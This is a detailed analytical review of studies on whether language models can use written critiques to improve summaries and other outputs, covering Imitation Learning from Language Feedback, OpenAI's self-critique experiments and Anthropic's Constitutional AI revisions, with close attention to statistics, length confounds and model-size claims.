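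The researchers aim to train a model $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, to match this distribution as closely as possible. They measure the mismatch by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. Minimizing it amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on summaries drawn from $p^*_c$.

Nobody can draw summaries from $p^*_c$ directly, because that would mean scoring every possible summary. The researchers therefore draw from a proposal distribution, which is easier to sample from and should be fairly close to the ideal one:

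$$q_c(x_1) = \sum_{x_0, f} \pi_\psi(x_1|c, x_0, f)\; p(f|c, x_0)\; \pi_\theta(x_0|c)$$

The three factors, read from right to left, are the steps of the procedure. The model generates a first summary $x_0$, a person writes a critique $f$ of it, and a refinement model $\pi_\psi$ takes both as input and generates $x_1$. The sum covers every first summary and critique that could have led to $x_1$.

Since the samples come from $q_c$ and not from $p^*_c$, each one needs a correction, called its importance weight:

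$$\omega^i = \frac{p^*_c(x_1^i)}{q_c(x_1^i)}$$

Here $x_1^i$ is the $i$-th refinement. The weight is high for a good summary that the recipe rarely produces. The researchers can't calculate it exactly, so they make three simplifications:

1. They treat $q_c$ as the same for all the refinements, on the grounds that human feedback is of high quality.
2. They replace $R(x_1|c)$ with $R(x_1|x_0, f, c)$, because it is easier to judge a summary with the earlier version and its critique at hand.
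3. They let $\beta$ go to infinity, so that only the refinement with the highest reward, $x_1^*$, counts.

That leaves a simple objective, which is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x_1^*|c)\right]$$

or, in words, to make the model as likely as possible to write the best refinement when it sees only the post.

The first simplification looks doubtful, but it hardly matters given the third. Suppose five refinements have rewards of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If their values of $q_c$ are equal, the one with the highest reward gets 24% of the weight at $\beta = 1$ and over 99% at $\beta = 50$. If the values of $q_c$ differ, a large enough $\beta$ still gives that refinement nearly all the weight. The result then depends on whether the right refinement has the highest reward.

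The assumption that matters for model size is in an appendix, where the researchers argue that a refinement will be better than the first summary because it draws on useful information in the critique. This assumption fails for a model that can't use the critique, and the equations don't show how large a model has to be to do so.

The final objective also doesn't include the critique. The critique affects training only through the refinement, so any part of it that the refinement model doesn't use is lost. A later method, *Text2Grad*, uses critiques more directly by linking each phrase to the words it concerns and adjusting the model's behavior on those words.

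The full ILF method is a loop in which the fine-tuned model writes new first summaries and people critique them. The main experiment ran the loop once. The equations use one model, but the experiment used two because FeedME wrote the first summaries and the researchers could fine-tune only the original Davinci.

### Posts, critiques and refinements

The posts came from the same Reddit collection as in the pilot. The researchers divided them into four sets:

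| Set | Posts | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,000 | Fine-tuning |
| Development | 200 | Comparing ways to choose a refinement; tuning settings |
| Validation | 500 | Comparing refinements with and without critiques |
| Test | 698 | Comparing the fine-tuned models |

The researchers hired 31 annotators through Surge AI, a data-labeling company, and spent $40,000 on the annotations and evaluations. FeedME wrote three summaries of each post. An annotator chose the better of the first two, wrote a critique of the third, and then wrote an ideal summary of up to 48 tokens.

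Each critique had to be short and address only the summary's most important flaw. Critiques averaged about 20 tokens. In the training set, 77% were about coverage, meaning that the summary left out something important, and 16% were about accuracy. For 92% of their critiques, annotators reported that the summary had no important flaw besides the one they critiqued. Such critiques should be easier for a model to follow than those of the pilot, which often made several points at once.

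People often disagree about which summary is better. When 17 annotators compared pairs of summaries for the same ten posts, any two annotators agreed 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. This disagreement tends to pull win rates toward 50%, because the better summary often loses.

FeedME then wrote five refinements of each summary. To choose among them, the researchers asked FeedME, in five wordings, whether each refinement incorporated the feedback or improved on the original summary in that respect. They kept the refinement with the highest average probability of a positive answer.

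### How much did the critiques add?

For the control condition, the researchers gave FeedME the post and its first summary and asked for "an excellent summary that is better than the given summary". The other prompt was almost the same but included the critique and told the model to incorporate it. Judges ranked the results on the 500 validation posts, and crowd workers separately checked whether each summary dealt with the main point of the critique:

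| Summary | Win rate against the first summary | Deals with the main point |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refinement | 59.4 ± 2.1% | 30.8 ± 2.1% |
| Critique-conditioned refinement, chosen at random | 63.9 ± 2.0% | 49.6 ± 2.2% |
| Critique-conditioned refinement, best of five | 69.1 ± 1.9% | 57.4 ± 2.2% |
| Annotator's ideal summary | 83.2 ± 1.7% | 74.0 ± 1.9% |

The critiques raised the win rate by 4.5 points, from 59.4% to 63.9%. If the two rates were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

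$$\sqrt{2.0^2 + 2.1^2} \approx 2.9$$

points. The gap is then about one and a half standard errors, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to +10 points. On these figures, the critiques could have been worth a good deal or nothing at all.

The rates are not really independent, because both kinds of refinement compete against the same first summaries of the same posts. A very poor first summary will probably lose to both, and a very good one will probably beat both. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two results on a post, the standard error becomes

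$$\sqrt{2.0^2 + 2.1^2 - 2\rho \times 2.0 \times 2.1}$$

With a correlation of 0.3 it falls to 2.4 points, and with 0.5 to about 2.1. The gap would be statistically significant by the usual test if the correlation were above about 0.37, which is quite possible, but Scheurer and colleagues didn't publish the correlation. They could also have answered the question without using the first summaries, by counting how often judges ranked the critique-conditioned refinement above the direct one for the same post.

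My best reading of the table would be that critiques probably helped a little.

 

*Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, the researchers' blog post on this study and a parallel one on code, called the feedback "the main reason for the improvements". But in the researchers' own results for summaries, about two thirds of the gain came from asking the model to try again. A randomly chosen refinement that used feedback scored 13.9 points above the 50% that would mean no improvement, while direct refinement without a critique scored 9.4 points above it.

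Choosing the best of five refinements added another 5.2 points. Some of that gain may also come from the critiques, since the selection depended on them. But the researchers again reported no best-of-five result for direct refinements, so the effect of the critiques can't be separated from the effect of choosing among five.

The evidence that the model used the critiques is much stronger. It addressed the main point 49.6% of the time with a critique and 30.8% without one, a difference of 18.8 percentage points, or about six standard errors.

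Critiques can have a large effect on content but a small effect on preference. Suppose they improve summaries only by getting the model to address the main point. They changed whether it did so on about 19% of posts, so a 4.5-point overall gain would mean that fixing the point raised a summary's chance of winning by about 24 points on those posts, which is plausible for one correction.

Even the largest model missed the main point of a short, single-point critique about half the time, so the abstract's claim that large language models "accurately incorporate feedback" is generous. The 74% for human summaries is not a fair target, however. Scheurer and colleagues noted that people reached it without receiving the feedback, but the annotator who wrote each ideal summary also wrote the critique, and so already knew it.

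### Length as a rival explanation

Before settling on a way to choose refinements, the researchers compared several on the 200 development posts. These are the win rates of each method's choice against a refinement picked at random:

| Method of choosing | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Longest refinement | 65.0 ± 2.7% |
| 13B model trained on 5,000 human comparisons | 63.3 ± 2.7% |
| Davinci trained on the same comparisons | 61.8 ± 2.9% |
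| FeedME, average of five questions | 56.0 ± 3.0% |
| FeedME, single questions | 50.0% to 58.0% |
| Similarity to the critique | 48.3 ± 3.0% |

Choosing the longest refinement worked better than asking FeedME which one incorporated the feedback, and at least as well as using two models trained on thousands of human judgments. Scheurer and colleagues set length aside as a "task-specific heuristic", which is reasonable for a method meant to work on other tasks too. But they wrote in the 2023 caption that the average of five questions "performs best", although length and two of the single questions had higher win rates.

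Longer summaries may have won because they were better. The first summaries averaged 29 tokens and the annotators' ideal ones 41, so revisions had plenty of room under the 48-token limit to add missing facts. The judges' instructions also gave the most weight to covering the important information and less to being concise. Or the judges may have favored length for its own sake. The win rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

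Length complicates the comparison between refinements with and without critiques. More than three quarters of the critiques asked for missing information, so they probably made the refinements longer. Picking the longest of five raised the win rate by 15 points over a random choice, and a much smaller difference in length might produce a 4.5-point gap. The researchers reported average lengths for the first summaries and the human ones but not for the refinements, so readers can't correct for length even roughly.

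Length could also have inflated the share of refinements that dealt with the main point, because a longer summary can hold more facts and is more likely to include the missing one. A good control would have been to give every summary the same general critique, such as that it leaves out important details. That critique would have been roughly right for most of the posts, and any advantage of the real critiques over it would have come from their specific content.

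### Fine-tuning on the refinements

The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Davinci on refinements, on the annotators' ideal summaries and on FeedME's first summaries. Judges then compared the models' summaries of the 698 test posts with ideal summaries by the annotators. A second evaluation followed, with a partly different set of methods. These are the win rates after training on 5,000 posts:

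| Model | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci trained on refinements (ILF) | 31.3 ± 1.7% | 36.0 ± 1.8% |
| Davinci trained on human summaries | 28.9 ± 1.7% | 35.4 ± 1.8% |
| Davinci trained on first summaries | 27.3 ± 1.7% | not tested |
| FeedME without further training | 22.5 ± 1.6% | not tested |

ILF did clearly better than FeedME. It led training on human summaries by 2.4 points in the first evaluation, about one standard error, and by 0.6 points in the second. It is safer to call these two methods equally good than to say, as Scheurer and colleagues did, that ILF is better. The comparison with training on first summaries shows what refinement added. ILF led by four points there, about 1.7 standard errors if the rates are treated as independent.

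The second evaluation reused the two models' summaries of the same posts, but the models' win rates rose by 4.7 and 6.5 points. The researchers attributed the increases to the different set of competing summaries and to noise in human judgments. These increases are larger than the differences between the training methods, and the reported standard errors don't fully account for them.

Refinements worked as well as human summaries for fine-tuning, even though judges liked the human ones much better. Scheurer and colleagues suggested that refinements are easier for the model to imitate. Before any fine-tuning, Davinci's loss was 1.37 on the refinements and 1.61 on the human summaries, which means that the refinements were closer to what it would have written. In the blog post, the researchers acknowledged that they had not shown ILF to be more sample-efficient, or able to get more out of each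 example.

With only 100 training posts, ILF had no advantage. Training on refinements and training on first summaries both gave a win rate of 19.6 ± 1.5%, slightly below FeedME's 20.8 ± 1.5%. At 1,000 posts, the researchers accidentally used the wrong value of one training setting for both methods. They judged the effect minimal, and their measurements support that.

The study's best result was a win rate of 50.8 ± 1.9% against the human summaries. To get it, the ILF model wrote 64 summaries of each post, and a reward model, trained on comparisons to predict what people prefer, chose one. Choosing from 64 FeedME summaries in the same way gave 45.1 ± 1.9%. So selection added almost 15 points to the ILF model's 36.0%, and replacing FeedME with the ILF model added about six. "Human-level" is a fairer description here than in the pilot, because these human summaries were much better, but most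 of the improvement came from the comparisons and repeated attempts.

The reward model, which had 13B parameters, correctly predicted which of two summaries people would prefer 73.4 ± 1.9% of the time on the validation posts, compared with 74.2 ± 2.0% for Davinci and 69.6 ± 2.0% for a 1.3B model. All three were trained on the 5,000 comparisons. The 13B model therefore judged summaries about as well as the 175B Davinci, but revising summaries is a different skill, and the researchers did not test the smaller models on it. Size is not decisive for writing summaries either. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2025) describes an 8B model, trained on feedback from other models, that outperformed one nearly ten times as large at producing summaries people prefer.

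The researchers also trained the 175B-parameter Davinci on 5,000 examples to write a critique of a FeedME summary and then a refinement, with no human help at test time. Its win rate was 26.1 ± 1.7%, about ten points below the model trained to write the improved summary directly. They suspected that writing both the critique and the refinement was too difficult for the model with the data and settings they had.

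### Repeated rounds

The researchers tried the full loop on a small scale, with 100 new critiques in each round. Two rounds did slightly better than fine-tuning the first-round model on another 100 first-round refinements, with a win rate of 53.2 ± 1.9%.

A tougher comparison is with a model trained from the start on an equal number of first-round refinements. The researchers tested two ways of using the later rounds. One was to keep fine-tuning the same model, and the other was to pool the refinements from all rounds and train a fresh copy of Davinci on them:

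| Method | Two rounds, 200 refinements | Three rounds, 300 refinements |
|---|---|---|
| Keep fine-tuning the same model | 49.4 ± 1.9% | 50.9 ± 1.9% |
| Pool the refinements and start afresh | 48.9 ± 1.9% | 55.6 ± 1.9% |

Only the pooled version with three rounds was clearly better than its baseline. Scheurer and colleagues guessed that a model that goes through the rounds one after another forgets some of what it learned earlier. That would explain why the two methods differed at three rounds, but not why pooling failed to help at two, which they said was unclear. They warned that the training settings might have had a large effect. The results are a reason to try more rounds, but they don't establish that repeating the loop works.

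### Why the results differed from the pilot

Three findings changed between the two studies. Fine-tuning on 100 refinements no longer beat the alternatives, direct refinement now improved the summaries, and similarity to the critique stopped working as a way to choose among refinements. The researchers listed seven differences that might be responsible. Five of them are easy to set side by side:

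| | Pilot, 2022 | Larger study, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of refinement | Similarity to the critique | FeedME's answers to five questions |
| Human summaries used for comparison | By Reddit users | By paid annotators |
| Instructions for critiques | Say how to improve the summary | Name the main flaw, in any form |
| Critics and judges | The researchers | 31 annotators |
| Posts for the final test | 100 | 698 |

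The other two were the prompts and the settings for sampling and fine-tuning. The researchers did not vary these factors one at a time, so each is only a possible explanation.

The gap between refinements with and without critiques shrank from about ten points to 4.5, mostly because the control improved. Direct refinements, which served as the control, rose from 50.3% to 59.4%, while critique-conditioned ones rose only from 60.5% to 63.9%. In the pilot, the model often returned the first summary unchanged when it had no critique. The new prompt explicitly asked for something better than the given summary, and this, or the new sampling settings, may have led the model to actually revise it. If so, the pilot overstated the benefit of critiques because its control was weak. But both gaps are uncertain enough that chance could also account for the difference between them.

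Scheurer and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning result was due to the critiques, which were more varied when hired annotators wrote them. That explanation is harder to believe, because the training examples don't seem to have been any worse. The selected refinements beat the first summaries about as often as in the pilot, 69.1% of the time compared with 67.0%.

The better human summaries lowered every model's win rate, but they don't explain why the ILF model lost its advantage over FeedME either. In the pilot, Davinci trained on refinements had nearly twice FeedME's odds of beating a human summary. In the larger study, FeedME's win rate was 20.8%, so the same advantage would have given the ILF model a rate of about 34%. Its actual rate was 19.6%. Different training settings might be the reason, or the pilot's single judge, one of the researchers, might have had unusual preferences.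 The larger study deserves more weight because it had seven times as many test posts and independent judges.

### What the journal version kept of the size claim

In both 2022 and 2023, Scheurer and colleagues concluded from the word-deletion test that only 175B models accurately incorporate feedback.

In 2024 Scheurer and colleagues, now with Angelica Chen as first author, merged the summarization study with their work on code and published it in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The main summarization results are the same, but the claim about 175B parameters is gone. The word-deletion test is gone too, with no section of its own even in the appendices. The comparison of refinements with and without critiques moved to an appendix, and the caption about FeedME's five questions no longer includes the claim that they are the best way to choose refinements.

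The journal article describes ILF as "not model-specific", provided that there is "a sufficiently capable LLM" to write the refinements. It doesn't specify a parameter count for that LLM. In the half of the article about code, a fine-tuned 6.1B model writes the refinements.

The researchers didn't explain why they left the test out. They may have needed the space, or the test may have fitted badly with the finding that a 6.1B model could use feedback. Leaving the claim out isn't a retraction, but the journal version contains no threshold near 100 billion parameters, so anyone who cites this work for one has to rely on the two earlier papers.

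## OpenAI's test of critiques and refinements across five models

Unlike the New York researchers, Saunders and colleagues compared models of different capability on summaries. They fine-tuned five models on the same data, had each one critique and revise its own summaries, and asked people whether the revisions were better than the originals. Only the stronger models improved their summaries. But the weakest models also failed when they revised without a critique, so they may have been poor at revising in general.

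### The task and the training data

In topic-based summarization, a model summarizes what a text contains about one topic, such as the setting of the Minecraft story. OpenAI's labelers wrote more than 6,000 questions for this task, with answers, about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They aimed for answers of two to ten sentences, which left more room for revision than the 48-token Reddit summaries. For most passages, they also included a topic the text does not cover, for which the correct response is "No answer".

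The labelers then critiqued answers that models had written. Each critique had to make one specific point, and the labeler then wrote a refinement to address it. If an answer had several flaws, the labeler addressed them one at a time, each time revising the latest version. As a result, about half of the refinement examples start from a model's answer, and the other half from one that a labeler had already partly rewritten.

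Each of the five models learned all of these tasks together:

| Task | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Answer the question | 6,235 |
| Decide whether an answer has any flaws | 31,279 |
| Write a critique of an answer | 15,277 |
| Decide whether a critique is valid and helpful | 41,724 |
| Refine an answer | 14,323 |

People wrote the critiques in all 14,323 refinement examples. During training, the researchers removed the critique from half of them, so each model trained on roughly 7,000 examples of refinement with a critique and 7,000 of direct refinement. The models also trained on data from earlier question-answering and summarization tasks, including another 19,194 refinement examples.

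The smaller models in the word-deletion test were given only a prompt, and may have failed because they couldn't identify the task from it. That explanation is much less likely for the models in OpenAI's test, which were trained on thousands of demonstrations.

The models learned to revise from critiques written by people, but in the experiment they used their own critiques, which were often worse. The paper describes no training examples in which the model should ignore a bad critique.

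### A scale measured in loss

Saunders and colleagues started from five pretrained models that were not directly comparable, partly because OpenAI had trained them on different text. They ranked the models by their loss on held-out examples after fine-tuning, and used "model scale" to mean this loss.

If a text has $T$ tokens and the model gives the $t$-th one a probability of $p_t$, then

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

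The loss is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. A loss of 1.5 nats means the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%. At 1.4 nats, the probability is 25%. Stronger models have a lower loss and appear further to the right in the plots.

The researchers chose this measure because, among the models they could compare directly, those with more parameters had lower losses. Loss is a sensible way to rank the models, but it doesn't give their sizes. To convert a loss into billions of parameters, a reader would need the sizes of some of the models and a rule linking size to loss that holds despite differences in their training text. The paper contains neither, and it doesn't identify the strongest model as the 175B GPT-3. Extra training also lowers the loss, so ranking the models by loss might not rank them by size.

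In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) wrote that models below roughly 50 billion parameters can't understand and act on a critique, citing Saunders and colleagues and a paper on dialogue models. Nothing in OpenAI's paper supports that figure. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, an Alignment Forum commentary by someone who had worked with the OpenAI team, described the horizontal axis of the main plot as "model size". That is a natural shorthand, but it obscures that nobody outside OpenAI can tell where 50 or 100 billion parameters would fall on the axis.

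### How a model revised its own summary

In the fullest version of the experiment, a single model went through these steps:

1. It wrote an answer to a question about a text.
2. It wrote several critiques of that answer and scored each one for helpfulness.
3. It wrote a refinement based on the critique with the highest score.
4. It gave both the answer and the refinement a critiqueability score, its estimate of the probability that a text has a flaw, and kept the one with the lower score.

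The last step lets a model keep a good answer unchanged. Rewriting a flawless answer can't improve it and may make it worse, and labelers found nothing to criticize in over 30% of the best models' answers, compared with less than 15% of the worst models'.

People then compared the result with the same model's first answer, so a weak model only had to improve on its own weak answer.

The researchers compared several procedures:

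| Procedure | What the model writes after its first answer | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers | Eight answers from scratch | The answer with the lowest critiqueability score |
| Direct refinement | One refinement, with no critique | The refinement or the original |
| One critique | One critique and one refinement | The refinement or the original |
| Best of several critiques | Several critiques and one refinement | The most helpful critique, then the refinement or the original |
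| Best of eight direct refinements | Eight refinements, with no critique | The refinement with the lowest critiqueability score |

They also tested forced refinement, in which the model can't fall back on its first answer. This test is harsher, but it shows more clearly how good the refinements are.

### Larger models improved and smaller ones did not

Both direct and critique-conditioned refinements were clearly better than the original answers in the larger models, but had "little to no effect" in the smaller ones. When the researchers forced the models to refine, the small ones were "exceptionally bad" at refining from critiques.

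Saunders and colleagues reported the win rates only in plots and called the results somewhat noisy. The commentary on the Alignment Forum mentions a win rate of 60%, apparently for the best procedure at the largest scale. Its author found this suggestive but too small to be decisive evidence that the critiques were good.

In the larger models, the critiques themselves made much less difference than the researchers' headline finding might suggest:

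| Comparison | Result in the larger models |
|---|---|
| One critique against direct refinement | No clear advantage for the critique |
| Best of several critiques against one direct refinement | Critiques appear to be ahead |
| Best of several critiques against the best of eight fresh answers | About equal |
| Best of several critiques against the best of eight direct refinements | Direct refinement is possibly ahead |

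Refining with critiques beat direct refinement only when the model could choose among several critiques and direct refinement got a single attempt. With eight attempts, direct refinement did as well and may have done better. Choosing among finished refinements has an advantage over choosing among critiques, because a model can write a poor refinement from an excellent critique. The researchers could have removed this advantage by generating eight critique-conditioned refinements and choosing among them by critiqueability score, but they reported no such test.

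People have summarized these results in opposite ways. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), the company's announcement of the study, better critiques lead to better improvements than worse critiques or none, which fits the comparison with one direct refinement. Akyürek and colleagues instead cited the study as evidence that the largest model does better with direct refinement than with its own critiques, which fits the comparison with eight direct refinements.

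Two of the paper's examples show how direct refinement can do so well. In the Minecraft case, the model still added that "the setting is in a video game" without seeing a critique. This addressed the same flaw as the critique, though it didn't name the game. In another example, the first answer left out the result of a cricket tournament. Given the best critique, a request to name the winners, the model added that Sri Lanka had won. The direct refinement added exactly the same sentence. The researchers printed only cases where all the refinements beat the original, so these examples can't show how often this happened.

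### Were the small models bad at using critiques?

If only large models can use critiques, refinement with a critique should beat direct refinement in large models but not in small ones. In OpenAI's results, a single critique had no clear advantage over direct refinement even in the larger models, and the small models gained little or nothing from either kind of refinement. The benefit of revising grew with model size, with or without a critique.

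The small models failed to improve on their first answers without a critique, even though they had been trained on thousands of examples of people improving such answers. A general weakness would explain why they failed both with and without critiques. For instance, a model might not find the missing fact in the text, or it might damage correct sentences while adding a new one.

The forced refinements are some evidence of a more specific problem, since the researchers singled out the ones that small models wrote from critiques as especially bad. But a model could do badly on this test even if it followed critiques perfectly. Suppose a small model writes a correct summary, then a critique that wrongly claims a character died, and then adds the death to the summary. Following the critique made the summary worse. Direct refinement avoids this source of error because the model revises the summary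 without a critique.

Step 4, in which the model chooses between its original and its refinement, also affects the win rates. Suppose a model's refinements are no better than its first answers on average, so that each is equally likely to be better or worse, and that the model picks the better of the two with probability $a$. If it keeps the original, the result is a tie. Its win rate is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(a + \frac{1-a}{2}\right) + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{a}{2} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{a}{2}$$

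The first term covers refinements that are better than the original, and the second covers those that are worse. A model that chooses at random gets a win rate of 50%, and one that always chooses correctly gets 75%. A model that chooses correctly 70% of the time gets 60%, the same figure as in the commentary. So a 60% win rate could come entirely from the model's ability to tell which of two answers is better, even if its refinements don't tend to be better than its first answers.

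The small models seem to have failed because they rarely wrote a revision worth keeping, rather than because they were bad at choosing. In a separate experiment, Saunders and colleagues had each model write several fresh answers and choose one by critiqueability score. The gains from choosing increased only slightly with scale, so the small models could evidently pick out better answers when there were some to pick. Their results for refinement, however, were flat, and their forced refinements were poor.

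### One model in every role

The same model did every step, including the scoring, so a stronger model had a better first draft, a better critique and more skill at revising. The experiment shows how the whole procedure changed with scale, but it can't show how much each part contributed.

Larger models wrote critiques of their own answers that people rated as helpful more often, even though those answers had fewer obvious flaws. Saunders and colleagues also had models critique one another's answers, to separate the critic's skill from the difficulty of the answer. They didn't report a similar test for refinement, such as having a small model revise its answers using the largest model's critiques.

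OpenAI's test set contained 1,823 refinement examples with human-written critiques, which would have allowed an even better test. The researchers could have given those critiques to all five models, with direct refinement as the control, to see whether small models could use good critiques.

Akyürek and colleagues later ran part of the missing experiment on OpenAI's data. They kept the reviser fixed, using a GPT-3 model called code-davinci-002, and changed the source of the critiques. One source was T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, which they had trained to imitate the human critiques. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding critiques that led to better revisions. They scored the revised summaries by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a text shares with a summary written by a person:

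| Source of the critique | ROUGE-1 of the revised summary |
|---|---|
| None ("Improve the answer.") | 54.3 |
| Small model trained on human critiques | 53.2 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 55.1 |
| People | 58.3 |

The reviser scored four points higher with human critiques than with none, and about a point lower with critiques from the small imitator. The reviser was the same in both cases, so a weak critic can eliminate the benefit of critiques even if the reviser is able to use good ones. The small models in OpenAI's study may have had this problem, but their direct refinements were also poor, so weak critiques were not their only problem.

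The advantage of human critiques in this table may be somewhat inflated. In OpenAI's data, labelers wrote improved summaries along with their critiques, so a critique may contain some of the words that raise the ROUGE-1 score. Word overlap is also a crude measure of quality.

Akyürek and colleagues also mention in a footnote that only the largest GPT-3 model (175B) could handle critique-conditioned refinement. Scheurer and colleagues based a similar claim on word deletion, whereas Akyürek and colleagues were revising summaries. But this is an informal observation, because they gave no scores for smaller models and didn't say which ones they had tried or on which of their three tasks.

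### Separating the critic from the reviser

A much later study varied the three roles separately. Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, used six Qwen3 models with between 0.6B and 32B parameters and four Gemma 3 models with between 1B and 27B. They kept the largest model of a family in two of the roles and tried each size in the third. One of their five tasks was to summarize 500 news articles, and they measured the share of the key points in a reference summary that the model's summary covered. These are the gaps between the best and worst sizes in each role, in percentage points:

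| Role in which the size varied | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the first summary | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Critic | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Reviser | 23.4 | 16.8 |

The critic's size mattered least in both families, though for Qwen3 it mattered nearly as much as the first writer's size. Even the 0.6B critic's critiques raised the share of key points covered in the summaries by about five percentage points on average, compared with revising without critiques.

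In the main Qwen3 experiment, the 0.6B reviser made the 32B model's output worse on all five tasks. Yang and colleagues examined 50 of these failures by hand. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, and the small reviser typically changed correct parts of the output while trying to apply it. In the other nine, the small reviser followed bad advice that the 32B reviser ignored.

This makes it more likely that OpenAI's small models also failed mainly as revisers, but the evidence is indirect. The models come from different generations, so a 4B model in 2026 may revise better than a much larger one did in 2022. The measure also rewards coverage and doesn't penalize length, so a reviser could raise its score just by adding more facts.

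*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that an explicit self-critique step helped a 1.5B model more than the others it tested on mathematics problems. The step raised that model's score on a set of 500 problems from 55.6% to 58.0%, a gain of 12 problems. OpenAI found the opposite in 2022, when larger models benefited more, but the 1.5B model's gain is small and the task is very different from summarization.

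### How far to trust the judges

When two of OpenAI's labelers compared the same answers, they agreed about 75% of the time. A simple model gives an idea of what this does to a win rate. Suppose one answer in each pair is really better, and each labeler independently identifies it with probability $q$. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.75$$

which gives $q \approx 0.85$. If a method really produces the better answer with probability $w$, the labelers will report a win rate of

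$$0.5 + (2q - 1)(w - 0.5) \approx 0.5 + 0.71\,(w - 0.5)$$

An observed win rate of 60% then corresponds to a true rate of about 64%. Random mistakes of this kind shrink every difference by about 30%, so they can't explain why the larger models improved, but they could help hide a small improvement in the weaker ones.

Mistakes that the labelers share are more worrying, because agreement between labelers doesn't reveal them. Topic-based summarization has no answer key, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that people may trust a model's summary too much. In their other experiments, labelers working alone found flaws in 54% of one set of model answers, compared with 78% when they could see critiques by a model. Without help, labelers found a flaw that other labelers had deliberately planted in a summary only 27% of the time. Labelers may therefore give no credit to a refinement that corrects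 a subtle error, and may not penalize one that introduces such an error.

One of the printed examples seems to be a case of this. The article is about a dispute between Donald Trump and the mayor of Washington. The first answer quotes the local Black Lives Matter chapter, which dismissed the mayor's gesture as a way "to appease white liberals while ignoring our demands". The critique is that the answer leaves out Trump's views. The refinement adds some of them but also attributes the activists' complaint to Trump, which is almost certainly a mistake. The labeler still ranked it above the original.

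Length may also have influenced the labelers. In nine of the ten printed examples, all three refinements are longer than the first answer. The researchers selected these examples from the successes, so they show that a winning refinement was usually the old answer with a fact or two added. Some of these additions were real improvements. But a reader can see at a glance that an answer is more detailed, and has to go back to the text to check the added details. If larger models were just more likely to add material, that could account for part of their advantage.

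Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. The paper doesn't state how many comparisons each point is based on. With 400 independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of 2.5 points, so a true gain of three or four points could easily go undetected. The paper's phrase "little to no effect" allows for a small gain, but OpenAI's announcement described small models as "unable" to improve their outputs using their own critiques.

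## Dialogue experiments with models between 7 and 175 billion parameters

OpenAI sold GPT-3 models with 6.7B and 175B parameters but none in between, and it did not report model sizes for its summary experiment. Two studies by Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, tested sizes within that gap, but on dialogue. In one, models with up to 52B parameters revised their own harmful answers, and critiques made the most difference for the smaller models. In the other, the ability to give less biased answers when instructed to appeared at about 22B parameters.

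### Revising a harmful answer

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers. They started from models trained to be helpful by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model learns to write answers that the second one scores highly. Models trained only to be helpful will often help with harmful requests too.

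In the paper's simplest example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an app for it. The researchers then add a fixed request to identify what is harmful about the answer, and the model writes that the hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy and is possibly illegal. They add a second fixed request to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advises against the hacking.

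The cycle can start again from the revised answer, and the researchers ran it four times per prompt to produce their training data. Each time, they drew one of 16 pairs of requests at random. Some were about harm in general, and others about something specific, such as advice on committing crimes. The models sometimes wrote a critique when they should have written a revision, or the reverse, so the prompts also included handwritten examples of both. (In one of these, the critique states that arson "should be condoned", presumably a slip for "condemned".)

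For comparison, the researchers also asked for the rewrite without a critique. This control is similar to direct refinement of a summary, but harder to outperform. The New York researchers asked for a better summary without any hint of what was wrong, whereas the Anthropic researchers named the kind of flaw to remove. A model hardly needs a critique to identify the harm in the wifi answer. The comparison therefore comes close to measuring what a specific critique adds to a general one.

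### The preference-model score

A 52B preference model scored the revisions, so no person judged them directly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built such models. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and, at each turn, picked the more harmful of two responses. The preference model learned to give the other response the higher score.

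Only differences between scores have a meaning. If answers A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the predicted chance that people prefer A is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

A gap of 0.2 points corresponds to a predicted win rate of 55%, and a gap of one point to 73%. (One point is worth about 174 points on the Elo scale, which is best known from chess.)

The score depends on the choices of crowdworkers, who had tended to reward evasive answers. The researchers suspected that their preference models did the same, so a flat refusal may score better than it should. They also warned that high scores are less reliable. If most of the larger models' revisions scored in that range, the scores could have failed to reflect a real difference between revisions with and without critiques.

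### Did critiques help smaller models more?

The paper describes the result in three slightly different ways. According to the main text, revisions with critiques scored better in small models, but there was no noticeable difference in large ones. The plot's caption also reports better scores in small models, but describes critiques as "always slightly better" in large ones. The list of contributions at the start of the paper states that critiques improve harmlessness, without mentioning model size. These descriptions are consistent if the advantage in large models was real but tiny.

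Bai and colleagues found that critiques had a larger advantage over direct revision for smaller models, but this doesn't mean that small models wrote better revisions than large ones. They don't specify which models count as small, how many answers they compared or how large the advantage was, so the result can't be tied to a specific parameter count. However, every model they compared had well under 100 billion parameters. In OpenAI's experiments on summaries, by contrast, small models gained little or nothing from revising, with or without critiques.

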